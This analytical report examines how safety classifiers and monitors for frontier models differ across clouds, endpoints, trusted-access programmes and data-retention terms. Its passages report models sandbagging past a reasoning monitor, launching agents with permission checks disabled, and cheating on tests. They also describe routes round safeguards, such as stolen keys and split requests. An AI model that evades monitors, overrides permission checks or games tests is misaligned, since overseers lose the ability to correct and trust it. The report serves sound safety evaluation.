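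The Astra card's passage on the misalignment monitor does not mention Bedrock either, so neither company's account shows that the monitor runs there. AWS says it does not pass requests or answers to model developers, so a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions would have to run inside AWS. Two of Bedrock's interfaces have the same names as OpenAI's, but OpenAI's rules for pausing an agent on its Responses API may not apply to Amazon's version.

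Product names can mislead in the same way. The card lists Codex among the products where the monitor can pause a conversation. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) says customers can configure Codex and ChatGPT Work to use Astra on Bedrock, where the model runs on AWS's computers. Neither the card's passage on the monitor nor AWS's announcement says whether the monitor works in this set-up, so a business that uses Codex this way needs to ask OpenAI.

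There is slightly more evidence about safeguards against misuse. AWS's policy is to retain "classifier-flagged traffic" from OpenAI's models, which implies that a classifier screens Astra on Bedrock. AWS does not specify who built it, which subjects it covers or whether it can block an answer. The classifier might be the two-stage monitor that OpenAI says it uses "for all conversations", or Amazon's own system.

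On Azure, Microsoft runs its own abuse monitoring for OpenAI's models. In July 2025 guidance, it said it notifies customers of possible abuse and expects them to respond if they want to avoid an interruption. It also warned that detection may be less accurate when no human reviews a customer's data. The guidance predates Astra and concerns misuse by people, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's misalignment monitor runs on Azure.

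| Safeguard and cloud | What the card states | What other documentation adds | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals on any cloud | Test results for the model itself | – | Confirmed by the card, if the cloud runs the same weights |
| Fable 5.1 classifiers on Bedrock | "All traffic", with no routes named | AWS names cybersecurity and life sciences | Confirmed only by the partner |
| Fable classifiers in Foundry | "All traffic", with no routes named | Microsoft mentions them for Fable 5 | Confirmed only by the partner, for the June model |
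| Fable classifiers on Google Cloud | "All traffic", with no routes named | Google mentions unnamed Anthropic filters; Anthropic offers credit for refusals there | Implied outside the card |
| Astra misuse monitor on Bedrock | "For all conversations" | AWS refers to flagged traffic | Some classifier confirmed only by the partner |
| Astra misalignment monitor on Bedrock or Azure | Only OpenAI's own products and APIs | Nothing in the AWS and Microsoft pages described here | Stated by neither |

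### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights does not choose who hosts it. In its 2025 card for gpt-oss, OpenAI left businesses to rebuild its protections. It also recommended, but did not require, that they filter or summarise the model's raw reasoning before showing it to users, because OpenAI had not trained that reasoning to follow its content rules.

The protections around the same model weights depend on who hosts them. AWS offers gpt-oss on Bedrock but exempts it from the 30-day retention of flagged traffic that applies to OpenAI's other models. AWS's general abuse rules still apply, and it can suspend customers who break them. A cloud host can restore some of the account enforcement that OpenAI gave up when it released the weights, but the host decides how strict to be.

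Microsoft also hosts models from other companies. When it provides both the infrastructure and the interface, Microsoft processes the requests itself and does not share them with the model's developer. If filtering is on, its content filter screens requests and answers for certain kinds of harm. Microsoft has not evaluated the open models it takes from Hugging Face, a public library of models, so their presence in the catalogue is not evidence that they are safe.

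## Exceptions for enterprise customers, vetted users and private data terms

Two customers using the same endpoint can get different protection. One may belong to a programme that relaxes a classifier, or have a contract under which the developer does not store its conversations. A scope statement that names only the endpoint leaves out which accounts have exceptions and what those exceptions change.

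### OpenAI's programme for security work

OpenAI runs two trusted-access programmes for vetted users, Trusted Access for Cyber (also called Daybreak) for security work and Trusted Access for Biology Research for the life sciences. Both relax the limits on dual-use work that the misuse monitor adds to the model's own refusals, but OpenAI writes in the Astra card that neither removes monitoring or permits the highest-risk kinds of help.

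The case for an exception is strong in security because defenders use many of the same techniques as attackers. A security team may need to show that a flaw is exploitable before it can decide how urgently to fix it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

OpenAI measured how much Daybreak Blue, the lower of the programme's two tiers, changes what its models will do. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed. Proof-of-concept tasks test whether a flaw is real, and red-teaming is a simulated attack that the system's owner has authorised.

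| Kind of task | Astra, standard access | Astra, Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | 2.4% | 92% | 5% | 90% |
| Red-teaming | 7.4% | 76.9% | 8% | 66% |

Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on OpenAI's ordinary models, so differences in the weights do not explain these jumps. The standard scores reflect how much the safeguards block rather than the limits of Astra's ability. Astra completes fewer tasks than its predecessor under standard access but more under Blue.

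Blue leaves some safeguards in place. Both models completed all the tasks in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities, but Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced requests. OpenAI presents the low figure as a sign that the remaining safeguards work, but the figure does not distinguish requests Astra refused from those it attempted and failed.

Customers can no longer tell from the label "Daybreak Blue" alone which results to expect from Astra. When OpenAI released Astra, it gave only a limited set of organisations Daybreak access to the model and kept its full cybersecurity safeguards on. It limited advanced security work to a small group of testers at first and planned to extend it to Daybreak Blue later. According to OpenAI's current help page, any relaxation of these safeguards depends on the model as well as the tier. Daybreak Red is the higher tier, for advanced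 security assessments and controlled vulnerability research.

| Model | With Blue approval | With Red approval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
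| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A company with only Blue approval therefore gets Astra with its standard safeguards. The company's results will probably be closer to the 2.4% in the card than to the 92% that OpenAI reports under the Blue name.

Approval takes effect only once an administrator has enabled Daybreak for particular staff or API projects and it is on for the request in question. In the Codex app, Daybreak is off by default. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue but not Red, and OpenAI gives them only standard access unless they turn on extra account security.

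Whether an exception applies also depends on the endpoint. The Daybreak names that OpenAI lists for Amazon Bedrock are for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber, not Astra. GPT-6.1 Terra's standard safeguards still apply on the Chat Completions API, even for approved customers.

OpenAI attaches the most conditions to the specialist security model introduced in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November 2026. To use it through the API, an organisation needs Red approval, further approval for that model, a dedicated project and a list of permitted network addresses. The last two conditions respond to a risk in OpenAI's threat analysis for Astra, that someone takes over a trusted account. The attacker could then use permissions meant for defenders.

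### Biology, and Anthropic's two programmes

Only organisations can join Trusted Access for Biology Research. OpenAI checks each organisation and its intended use, and members can then get some potentially dual-use answers that other customers cannot. OpenAI still monitors members and blocks the most dangerous requests.

The card contains some evidence of how the standard safeguards hinder ordinary researchers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards on. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%. The programme can restore some of that lost help to a university or drug company, but a researcher without an eligible institution has no comparable route.

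Anthropic relaxes its safeguards on Mythos separately for each subject. It does this for biology through its Life Sciences Program, and in September it planned to do the same for security through its Cyber Verification Program. Only approved partners can use Mythos 5.1 and the newer Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

Anthropic's record-keeping also covers vetted users. The company stores prompts and answers from its Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days by default, and a temporary exemption for some business customers names only the Fable models. The partners with the fewest classifiers therefore appear to be under the strictest storage rule. This makes sense because the records can show whether they are keeping to the work Anthropic approved them for.

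### Claude Security

Anthropic vets anyone who wants to send their own prompts to Mythos 5.1, but it offers Claude Security, a code-scanning product that runs on the same model, to all Claude Enterprise customers. Because an Enterprise contract is not a check on whether someone should have access to advanced security capabilities, the product's design has to provide the protection that vetting otherwise would.

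The design Anthropic describes in the September card limits the model to code scanning, which rules out most of the tasks a vetted partner could otherwise give it. Having the model return repairs puts its skill to defensive use. Human review mainly protects the customer from a faulty repair and does little to stop a customer with bad intentions.

The strength of the design depends on details missing from that short description. A buyer or outside assessor would want to know how the product establishes that a customer has the right to scan a piece of code, whether users can give the model their own instructions, and which classifiers remain on.

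Stored records provide a second safeguard because Anthropic can examine them after a suspected misuse. Anthropic states that its retention rules "follow the model" wherever it is available. If that includes Claude Security, Anthropic would normally have at least 30 days of records.

OpenAI also offers security tools through its Daybreak plugin for Codex. One part scans code, investigates alerts and prepares repairs, and a second part supports authorised security assessments. OpenAI describes trusted access as the way to do defensive work outside the plugin.

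OpenAI does not let approved customers put Daybreak into anything that outside users can reach. Businesses that want to do so must apply to a separate partner programme. OpenAI's engineers help the partners it selects build and validate the product, "including safeguards and controls", so OpenAI reviews the product instead of each user.

Access through a product helps smaller companies, which need to find flaws in their software but may have no security specialists to apply for vetted access. However, the developer knows less about each user, so a weakness in the product's limits would affect every customer at once.

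### Account enforcement with and without an identifier

When a user behaves suspiciously, OpenAI may respond without a ban by monitoring the account more closely, moving it to stricter blocking, suggesting that the user apply for trusted access, or removing access to advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI writes that its thresholds and practices "vary by product surface" and will change over time. The same conduct could therefore lead to a warning in one product and a suspension in another.

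OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers the API models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, states that the API's safeguards differ from those in Codex. How the API's safeguards apply also depends on whether the customer includes a "safety identifier", a code that distinguishes one end user from another.

Suppose a company sells a programming tutor built on the API to 10,000 students, and one student repeatedly asks for help with attacks on other people's computers.

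| | The company sends no identifiers | The company sends a unique identifier for each student |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI can distinguish | One customer's traffic | Each student's traffic |
| Who may lose access to the model | The whole company, including the other 9,999 students | The one student, after human review and warnings |

A suspension appears to last seven days, since OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access sooner. The tutor could be out of service for a week because of one person whom its owner may also be unable to identify.

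The card says only that API customers "can" include the identifier. Avoiding a suspension is a good reason to include it, but only for customers who know the rule. Readers therefore cannot assume that OpenAI can act against individual end users across the API. Even when a customer includes the identifier, it is only as reliable as that customer's sign-up checks.

OpenAI concedes that account enforcement is "a coarse tool" in fields where the same request can be harmful or useful, and that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. It gives this as a reason for expanding trusted access. A security team outside the trusted access programme is therefore more likely to lose its account for legitimate defensive work.

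### What zero data retention changes

Zero data retention is a contract term under which the provider does not store a customer's requests or the answers to them. A classifier can still scan each request as it arrives and block it. But without a stored history, the provider cannot connect requests made on different days or investigate an incident afterward.

A thief might use a company's stolen access key for two weeks before anyone notices. Under ordinary terms, the developer could review those requests to see what the thief was trying to do and look for the same pattern in other accounts. Under zero data retention, the developer may have little more than its classifiers' past results, and the investigation depends on whatever logs the company kept.

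OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing safety checks for customers with zero data retention look at each interaction individually, but some serious risks become visible only across several. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes the same point about misuse spread over many sessions and accounts, and adds that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring.

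Private data terms can also make the immediate checks stricter. On its most capable security models, OpenAI applies extra blocks to individual requests from customers with zero data retention. Their software may receive an error in the middle of an answer. OpenAI also cannot always give these customers a detailed explanation when its misalignment monitor stops a conversation.

### The 30-day rule for Fable and its exceptions

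In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both on its own products and on other companies' platforms. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the requirement overrode existing zero-retention agreements. A bank that had negotiated such an agreement had to accept retention or keep using an older Claude model.

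Anthropic still keeps data from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for at least 30 days, and for longer if it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it. The company says it does this to detect misuse and that it does not train on business customers' data without explicit permission.

Anthropic has since made a temporary exception that lets eligible customers use Fable without data retention in applications for their own internal business. The exception does not automatically cover products they sell to others, though some companies may be able to extend it to their business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic. Real-time classifiers and Anthropic's enforcement systems still cover this traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception.

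The long-term replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic said it would introduce in phases from autumn 2026. It works as follows:

1. The customer stores its activity data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys if it wishes.
2. Anthropic's automated systems examine a moving window of that data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials.
3. The systems send any warning to the customer, whose own staff review it. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

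OpenAI's counterpart is Private Safety Processing, which also looks for patterns across requests without showing their content to OpenAI's staff. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account.

Customer review works well when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen key, because the customer's staff know what normal activity looks like and have a strong reason to act. It is weaker when the people who run the account are the ones misusing it. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement what happens if a customer dismisses a genuine warning. OpenAI's limited signal gives it some basis for acting on its own, but its staff cannot read the conversation to check the alert unless the customer shares it.

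When OpenAI previewed its system in August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's storage requirement. The two policies have since become more similar, as the table shows.

| | OpenAI's API | Anthropic's Fable models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary storage | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | At least 30 days |
| Zero data retention | By approval, on eligible endpoints | Temporary, for eligible customers' internal applications |
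| System for finding patterns in private data | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
| Power to withdraw the private terms | For particular customers and models, with written notice | At any time, including in response to misuse |

OpenAI no longer offers zero data retention on its own for its most capable security model, GPT-6 Cyber. It tells organisations using the model with zero data retention that, if their requests fail, they should check that Private Safety Processing is set up.

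OpenAI's data retention terms also vary by endpoint. OpenAI lists Responses and Chat Completions as eligible for zero data retention, but not the interfaces for agents, files or large batches of requests. Those interfaces may keep data they need for the customer's task even when the customer has turned on zero data retention. On every endpoint, if a classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review, even with zero data retention on.

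Even on an eligible endpoint, OpenAI can make a model unavailable to a particular customer on these terms. In some cases, it then stores the content encrypted and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. In others, it may keep flagged content for its staff to read if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Two companies with the same approval could therefore use the same model through the same endpoint under different rules about who can read their requests.

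### How many customers have exceptions

OpenAI's card describes two trusted-access programmes but does not give the number of approved accounts or their share of Astra's use, so readers cannot tell whether the exemptions cover a few dozen laboratories or a large share of business traffic. The closest available figures are older and rough. TestingCatalog reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was expanding the cybersecurity programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

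The share of traffic under an exception would be more useful than the share of accounts. If 1% of customers had an exception but sent 20% of the requests, a statement that a safeguard covered "99% of accounts" would be misleading. This is plausible for business software, where one customer may have thousands of staff or run agents all day. Separate figures for relaxed classifiers and zero data retention would be preferable, since an account can have either without the other.

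Developers have a reason not to name the organisations they approve for relaxed safeguards, because attackers could use the names to choose which accounts to target. Publishing only the total number of approved accounts would avoid that problem and still let readers weigh the benefit to defenders and scientists against the number of accounts a thief could exploit. OpenAI already includes the risk of such theft in its own analysis.

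## Whether a framework's risk conclusion holds for every way of reaching the model

A safety framework report ends with a judgement about risk. Two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Anthropic judges that the catastrophic risk from its models' help with known chemical and biological weapons is low. Customers and officials may rely on such conclusions without checking which classifiers run on which endpoint, so the developer has to make sure the conclusion holds for every endpoint or name the exceptions.

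### The premise about coverage

When a model has a dangerous ability, the argument for releasing it has three steps:

1. The model can, or may be able to, do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a known biological weapon.
2. The developer has put certain safeguards around the model.
3. The remaining risk is therefore acceptable.

The third step follows only if the safeguards apply wherever someone can access the ability. This premise is easy to miss because the first step concerns the weights and the second concerns the services around them. Besides the products on sale, people can reach a model through a contractor's rating tool, an employee's account, a stolen access key or a stolen copy of the weights.

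Some conclusions do not need the premise, because the developer judges that the model lacks the ability in the first place.

| Conclusion | Main ground | Depends on where safeguards run? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: low risk from help with known chemical and biological weapons | Safeguards | Yes |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare experts needed for novel weapons | Tests of ability | No |
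| Anthropic: Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cybersecurity tasks over Opus 4.8 | Classifiers | Yes |
| OpenAI: Astra is safe enough to release despite "Critical" cybersecurity ability | Training and safeguards | Partly |
| OpenAI: Astra is below "Critical" in biology | Tests of ability | No |
| OpenAI: Astra is below "High" in AI self-improvement | Tests of ability | No |

Conclusions about a model's abilities hold on every endpoint, but only if the tests measured those abilities correctly. OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound, since better prompting or tools might reveal greater ability. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the result does not show that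 it held back in the real assessments. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to hold back.

### Average and minimum protection

An invented example shows how much a single figure can hide. Suppose a developer offers a model through three endpoints.

| Endpoint | Share of traffic | Harmful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 99% |
| B | 9% | 99% |
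| C | 1% | 60% |

The traffic-weighted average is 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.09 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.9861, so the developer could report a block rate of 98.6%. But someone who can choose endpoint C faces a block rate of 60%. On C, 40% of harmful requests get through, about 29 times the average rate of 1.4%.

The average is the right figure for accidental or casual misuse, because people who ask a chat app for advice on a crash diet have not compared endpoints first, and the total harm depends roughly on how many bad answers the service gives. But the average should be weighted by each endpoint's share of harmful requests, which may differ from its share of traffic. If endpoint C received 20% of the harmful requests, the average would fall to 91.2%.

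The lowest block rate on any route is the better figure when a single success could be catastrophic and the actor is willing to look for the weakest route, which is mostly the case in framework reports. But the minimum should include only the routes open to that actor. If R(a) is the set of routes that actor *a* can reach, and b(i) is the block rate on route *i*, the protection against *a* is the smallest b(i) among the routes in R(a). A weak endpoint that only fifty vetted laboratories can use adds little to the risk from a stranger, unless the stranger can steal a laboratory's credentials.

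Identity checks and limited access reduce R(a), while account bans make repeated attempts harder. Suppose a harmful project needs ten useful answers and the service closes an account the first time it blocks a request. On endpoint C, the chance of getting all ten answers from one account would be 0.4 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10,000, if the attempts were independent. Without bans, the same person could keep asking after a blocked request. Bans help less if banned users can easily open new accounts.

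An endpoint with no classifier would still have a block rate above zero, because of the model's trained refusals.

### The contractor platforms that Anthropic's first risk report left out

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in safeguard coverage that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. The company had used blocking classifiers against biological weapons since May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

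A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging that would have sent flagged conversations for review. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated people its safeguards are meant to stop. In the terms of the example, the classifier block rate on these platforms was zero, and the identity check that might have made up for it was weak.

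When Anthropic found the gap, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 more came from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts, and found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

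This review is good evidence of what contractors did, though it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts. It is weaker evidence of what a determined person could have done. Anthropic wrote that someone with bad intentions could probably have gotten a job at one of its vendors before April 2026.

The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that sustained help is more dangerous but doubts that short exchanges are harmless, since a person may be stuck on only one or two problems. The shortness of the conversations is therefore more reassuring if would-be attackers need guidance throughout a project than if they need it at only a few points.

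Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* in February 2026, while the gap was still open. The report did not consider the feedback platforms, and in August Anthropic changed the February rating from "very low" to "low". This small change was due to that omission, not to the classifiers becoming worse at recognising harmful requests. Anthropic added that the discovery made other unknown gaps of this kind more likely. As Mowshowitz points out, the difference between "very low" and "low" is not strictly defined, so readers can't calculate how large a gap is compatible with either rating.

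A second incident involved the same vendors. According to The Next Web, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. One of those models was Claude Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, which they could access for about two weeks without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it.

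Based on the two cases, Mowshowitz thinks that if someone got past Anthropic's classifiers, there is a good chance they would have gone around them rather than found a jailbreak that defeats them. Jailbreak tests would not reveal that kind of gap.

### Anthropic's current conclusion on biology

In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic calls the risk from help with known weapons "low, but still not negligible". It relies on real-time classifiers, controls on who can be exempt from them, a bug bounty and threat intelligence, rapid responses to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. Including protection against theft shows that the company also considers routes other than its products, since a stolen copy of the model would have no classifiers.

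Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic technical training, who are unlikely to be able to steal a frontier model. Theft matters mainly for other actors, such as states, which might be able to steal one. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's security standard treats attacks by nation-states as out of scope. Anthropic presumes that well-resourced groups could already make known weapons and would gain little from AI help. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that making a task much easier matters even for a group that could manage it alone.

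For novel weapons, where well-resourced groups are the main concern, Anthropic bases its conclusion on the model's limits rather than on which products its safeguards cover. It judges that Mythos 5.1 has too few original ideas and too poor strategic judgement to replace a leading specialist, and that its mistakes often take expertise to catch. If this is right, theft or a missing classifier would not by itself give anyone a substitute for such a specialist. Anthropic still restricts dual-use biology research as a precaution.

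The conclusion about known weapons is reasonable for routes where the classifiers run. AWS confirms that they run on Bedrock for Fable 5.1, but the evidence for other partner clouds is weaker. The conclusion also depends on Anthropic knowing all the routes inside the company and at its contractors, and in February it did not know them all.

### Whether Fable 5.1 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8

Anthropic's conclusion on cybersecurity is easier to test because it compares two named models. Anthropic argues that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does, because the classifiers fired in all its capability tests and flagged requests usually go to Opus 4.8.

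Whether this holds on a given interface depends on the classifier, and not on the fallback.

| Interface | What a request for offensive work gets | Compared with asking Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with fallback | An answer from Opus 4.8 | The same |
| Classifier without fallback | A block | Less |
| No classifier | Whatever Fable 5.1's own training allows | Possibly more |

The conclusion therefore still holds on an interface without fallback, which may even be safer in another respect. Anthropic audited the whole Fable 5.1 system with its classifiers and fallback on, using about 720 simulated investigations, and found that fallback made several measures of behaviour slightly worse. The older models that took over were less well aligned, though also less capable of giving serious help. A block that ends the conversation avoids this problem but is worse for legitimate users.

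The conclusion would fail on an interface with no classifier. In Anthropic's tests with safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built working exploits for flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Anthropic reports Opus 4.8's scores in that model's own card, but the comparison with Opus 5 is enough to show that the classifiers block a much greater ability to build exploits than Opus 5 has.

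Fable's permission to look for flaws in source code is a smaller exception. In another test, on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found a vulnerability in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. Mythos 5.1 was better at building exploits, reaching the top grade on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. Anthropic thus permits looking for flaws, where Mythos 5.1 adds little over Opus 5, and blocks building exploits, where it adds more. Because the comparison is with Opus 5, it only partly supports a claim about Opus 4.8, an older model.

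A harder problem is that the capability tests use whole tasks with an obvious purpose. In the four Trajectory Labs sessions that ended in an exploit, the testers had split the work into requests that Anthropic permits, which the classifiers are not meant to block. The classifiers fire consistently on overt tasks, but this doesn't prove that Fable adds nothing to a longer effort. For such efforts, the risk conclusion depends on Anthropic's expectation that weaker models would do as well without Fable.

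Even if the inference holds completely, it means only that releasing Fable 5.1 adds no risk of this kind beyond that of Opus 4.8. It does not establish how much help Opus 4.8 gives.

### OpenAI's two kinds of harm

OpenAI says its safeguards for a model at Astra's level have to cover two pathways to severe harm: malicious people may use the model to attack well-protected systems, or the model may take harmful actions that nobody asked for. The company judged its safeguards sufficient for "release", a single event that put Astra into several products with different protections.

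For misuse, the first layer is Astra's trained refusals, which stopped 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests. If an endpoint relied only on those refusals and each attempt were independent, someone making ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The risk conclusion therefore depends on the other layers, and the premise that they cover every endpoint rests on OpenAI's statement that its misuse monitor works "for all conversations".

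OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must be able to "rapidly detect and contain" unwanted ("misaligned") actions by the model itself that could cause serious harm. OpenAI also says that its misalignment monitor does not run on the Chat Completions API and cannot automatically pause stateless requests, so the safeguards cannot fully meet this requirement on those routes.

The risk conclusion may still hold, because OpenAI treats the model's training as the first layer of protection and monitoring as the second. OpenAI tested Astra on very hard security tasks where the model could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Astra never tried to, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests. The effects of this kind of training are in the model's weights, so they also apply on Chat Completions. But six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does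 not establish reliability across settings". In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra still received flags for more serious misbehaviour, about half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The least protected route also matters less here than it does for misuse, because a malicious person can seek it out, while an agent normally runs wherever a customer has put it. If few customers use the unmonitored route for risky work, the average protection across routes is a fair guide to the danger. OpenAI may have made this argument in its internal Safeguards Report. The public summary gives the safeguards and the conclusion, so outsiders can't check how much weight the company gave to each route.

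A model may have more choice inside a developer's own systems. Anthropic found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 launched other agents with permission checks disabled, apparently to finish the user's task. According to the company's August risk report, which Mowshowitz quotes, one internal monitor samples 25% of potentially consequential actions in the most common coding set-ups. An additional sample covers 0.2% of other internal API traffic with signs of tool use.

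Anthropic concedes that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps. If it wanted to avoid detection, it would be like the misuser who chooses endpoint C, and the minimum would again be the right figure. Mowshowitz suggests giving every output a small random chance of review, so that no route is completely safe for a misbehaving model. The sampling rates are a useful disclosure, but neither September card gives comparable figures for customers' traffic.

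### What each framework assesses

The three developers all rate models' abilities under their frameworks, but they group models differently and judge the safeguards at different points.

| Developer | What gets a capability rating | What the judgement on safeguards covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Each model | All current models together in a risk report, with updates in each new card |
| OpenAI | Each model | Internal use and external release |
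| Google DeepMind | Each model, against set capability levels | The model's deployment, before general availability |

Anthropic's approach makes it possible to examine facilities that many models share, such as the contractor platforms, and to limit a conclusion to certain models. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the February conclusion on automated research as applying to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported even that conclusion.

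For some legal purposes, Anthropic also applies its Frontier Compliance Framework, under which it places a model in one of two cybersecurity tiers. The tiers inform the protections a model needs before broad release. Mythos 5.1 is in the lower tier because it has not shown novel offensive ability, but Anthropic added protections anyway as the model approached the higher tier. Anthropic assigns the tier to the underlying model, so Fable and Mythos share it even though their safeguards differ.

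OpenAI also rates risk by model, and it documents some variants separately. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a full card for GPT-6 Cyber and an addendum to the Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra. A card may describe differences between products, as the Astra card does for the misalignment monitor, but it does not give ChatGPT and the API separate risk ratings.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. It is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a greater risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk (2026), each level has its own approach to mitigation. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability".

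Google DeepMind publishes results in safety reports on individual models and summarizes them in the model cards. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company analyzes how the model could give attackers enough help to cause severe additional harm. It describes its estimates of that harm as highly uncertain and uses them mainly to set priorities. The analysis is about the model, but Gemini's business customers can adjust some of the filters around it, so a conclusion that held for every customer could not depend on filters that some of them had loosened.

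ConductAtlas, which summarises company policies, reports that a Google governance body must approve a safety case before general availability. A safety case is a structured argument, which others can assess, that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The safety case would be a good place to list each route to the model and explain why the one with the weakest safeguards is acceptable. But frontierrisk criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability, so the public would have to trust that the governance body had asked for such a list.

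Developers have a good reason not to publish the block rate of their weakest endpoint, since attackers could use it to choose a target. An outside reviewer could check the figures in private. METR's review drew on unpublished material from Anthropic, and developers could share a list of routes to the model in the same way. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of the August risk report, but had not done so when The Next Web described the report that month.

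## What laws and reporting standards require developers to say about coverage

California has required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information since 1 January 2026, and New York will from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, a voluntary code sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. None of these texts requires developers to publish a list of the endpoints where each safeguard runs. The EU code comes closest, but developers give most of the detail to a regulator in confidence.

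### The EU Code of Practice

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act duties underlying the code have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later, including powers to demand information and recall a model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

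Before putting one of the most advanced models on the EU market, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, list what it must contain. Several items bear on coverage:

- the versions of the model on sale or in use, and how their safeguards and risks differ
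- all the safety mitigations in place, with their limitations
- the system prompt
- the developer's assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into products
- the reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would fail

The developer must also explain how its mitigations account for the model's "release and distribution strategy". A company that sells through partner clouds must therefore show that its safeguards are adequate for that distribution channel.

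The code requires reporting by model, but it defines "model" broadly. The definition includes versions "with different safety and/or security mitigations", so Claude Fable and Claude Mythos would count as two versions despite their identical weights. It is less clear whether a model offered on two endpoints counts as two versions if a monitor runs on only one. The definition supports counting them separately, and signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing large-scale risks. If they do count separately, a Model Report that left out a partner cloud with weaker safeguards would be incomplete. The developer could probably leave the cloud out of its description of versions if the safeguards were the same everywhere.

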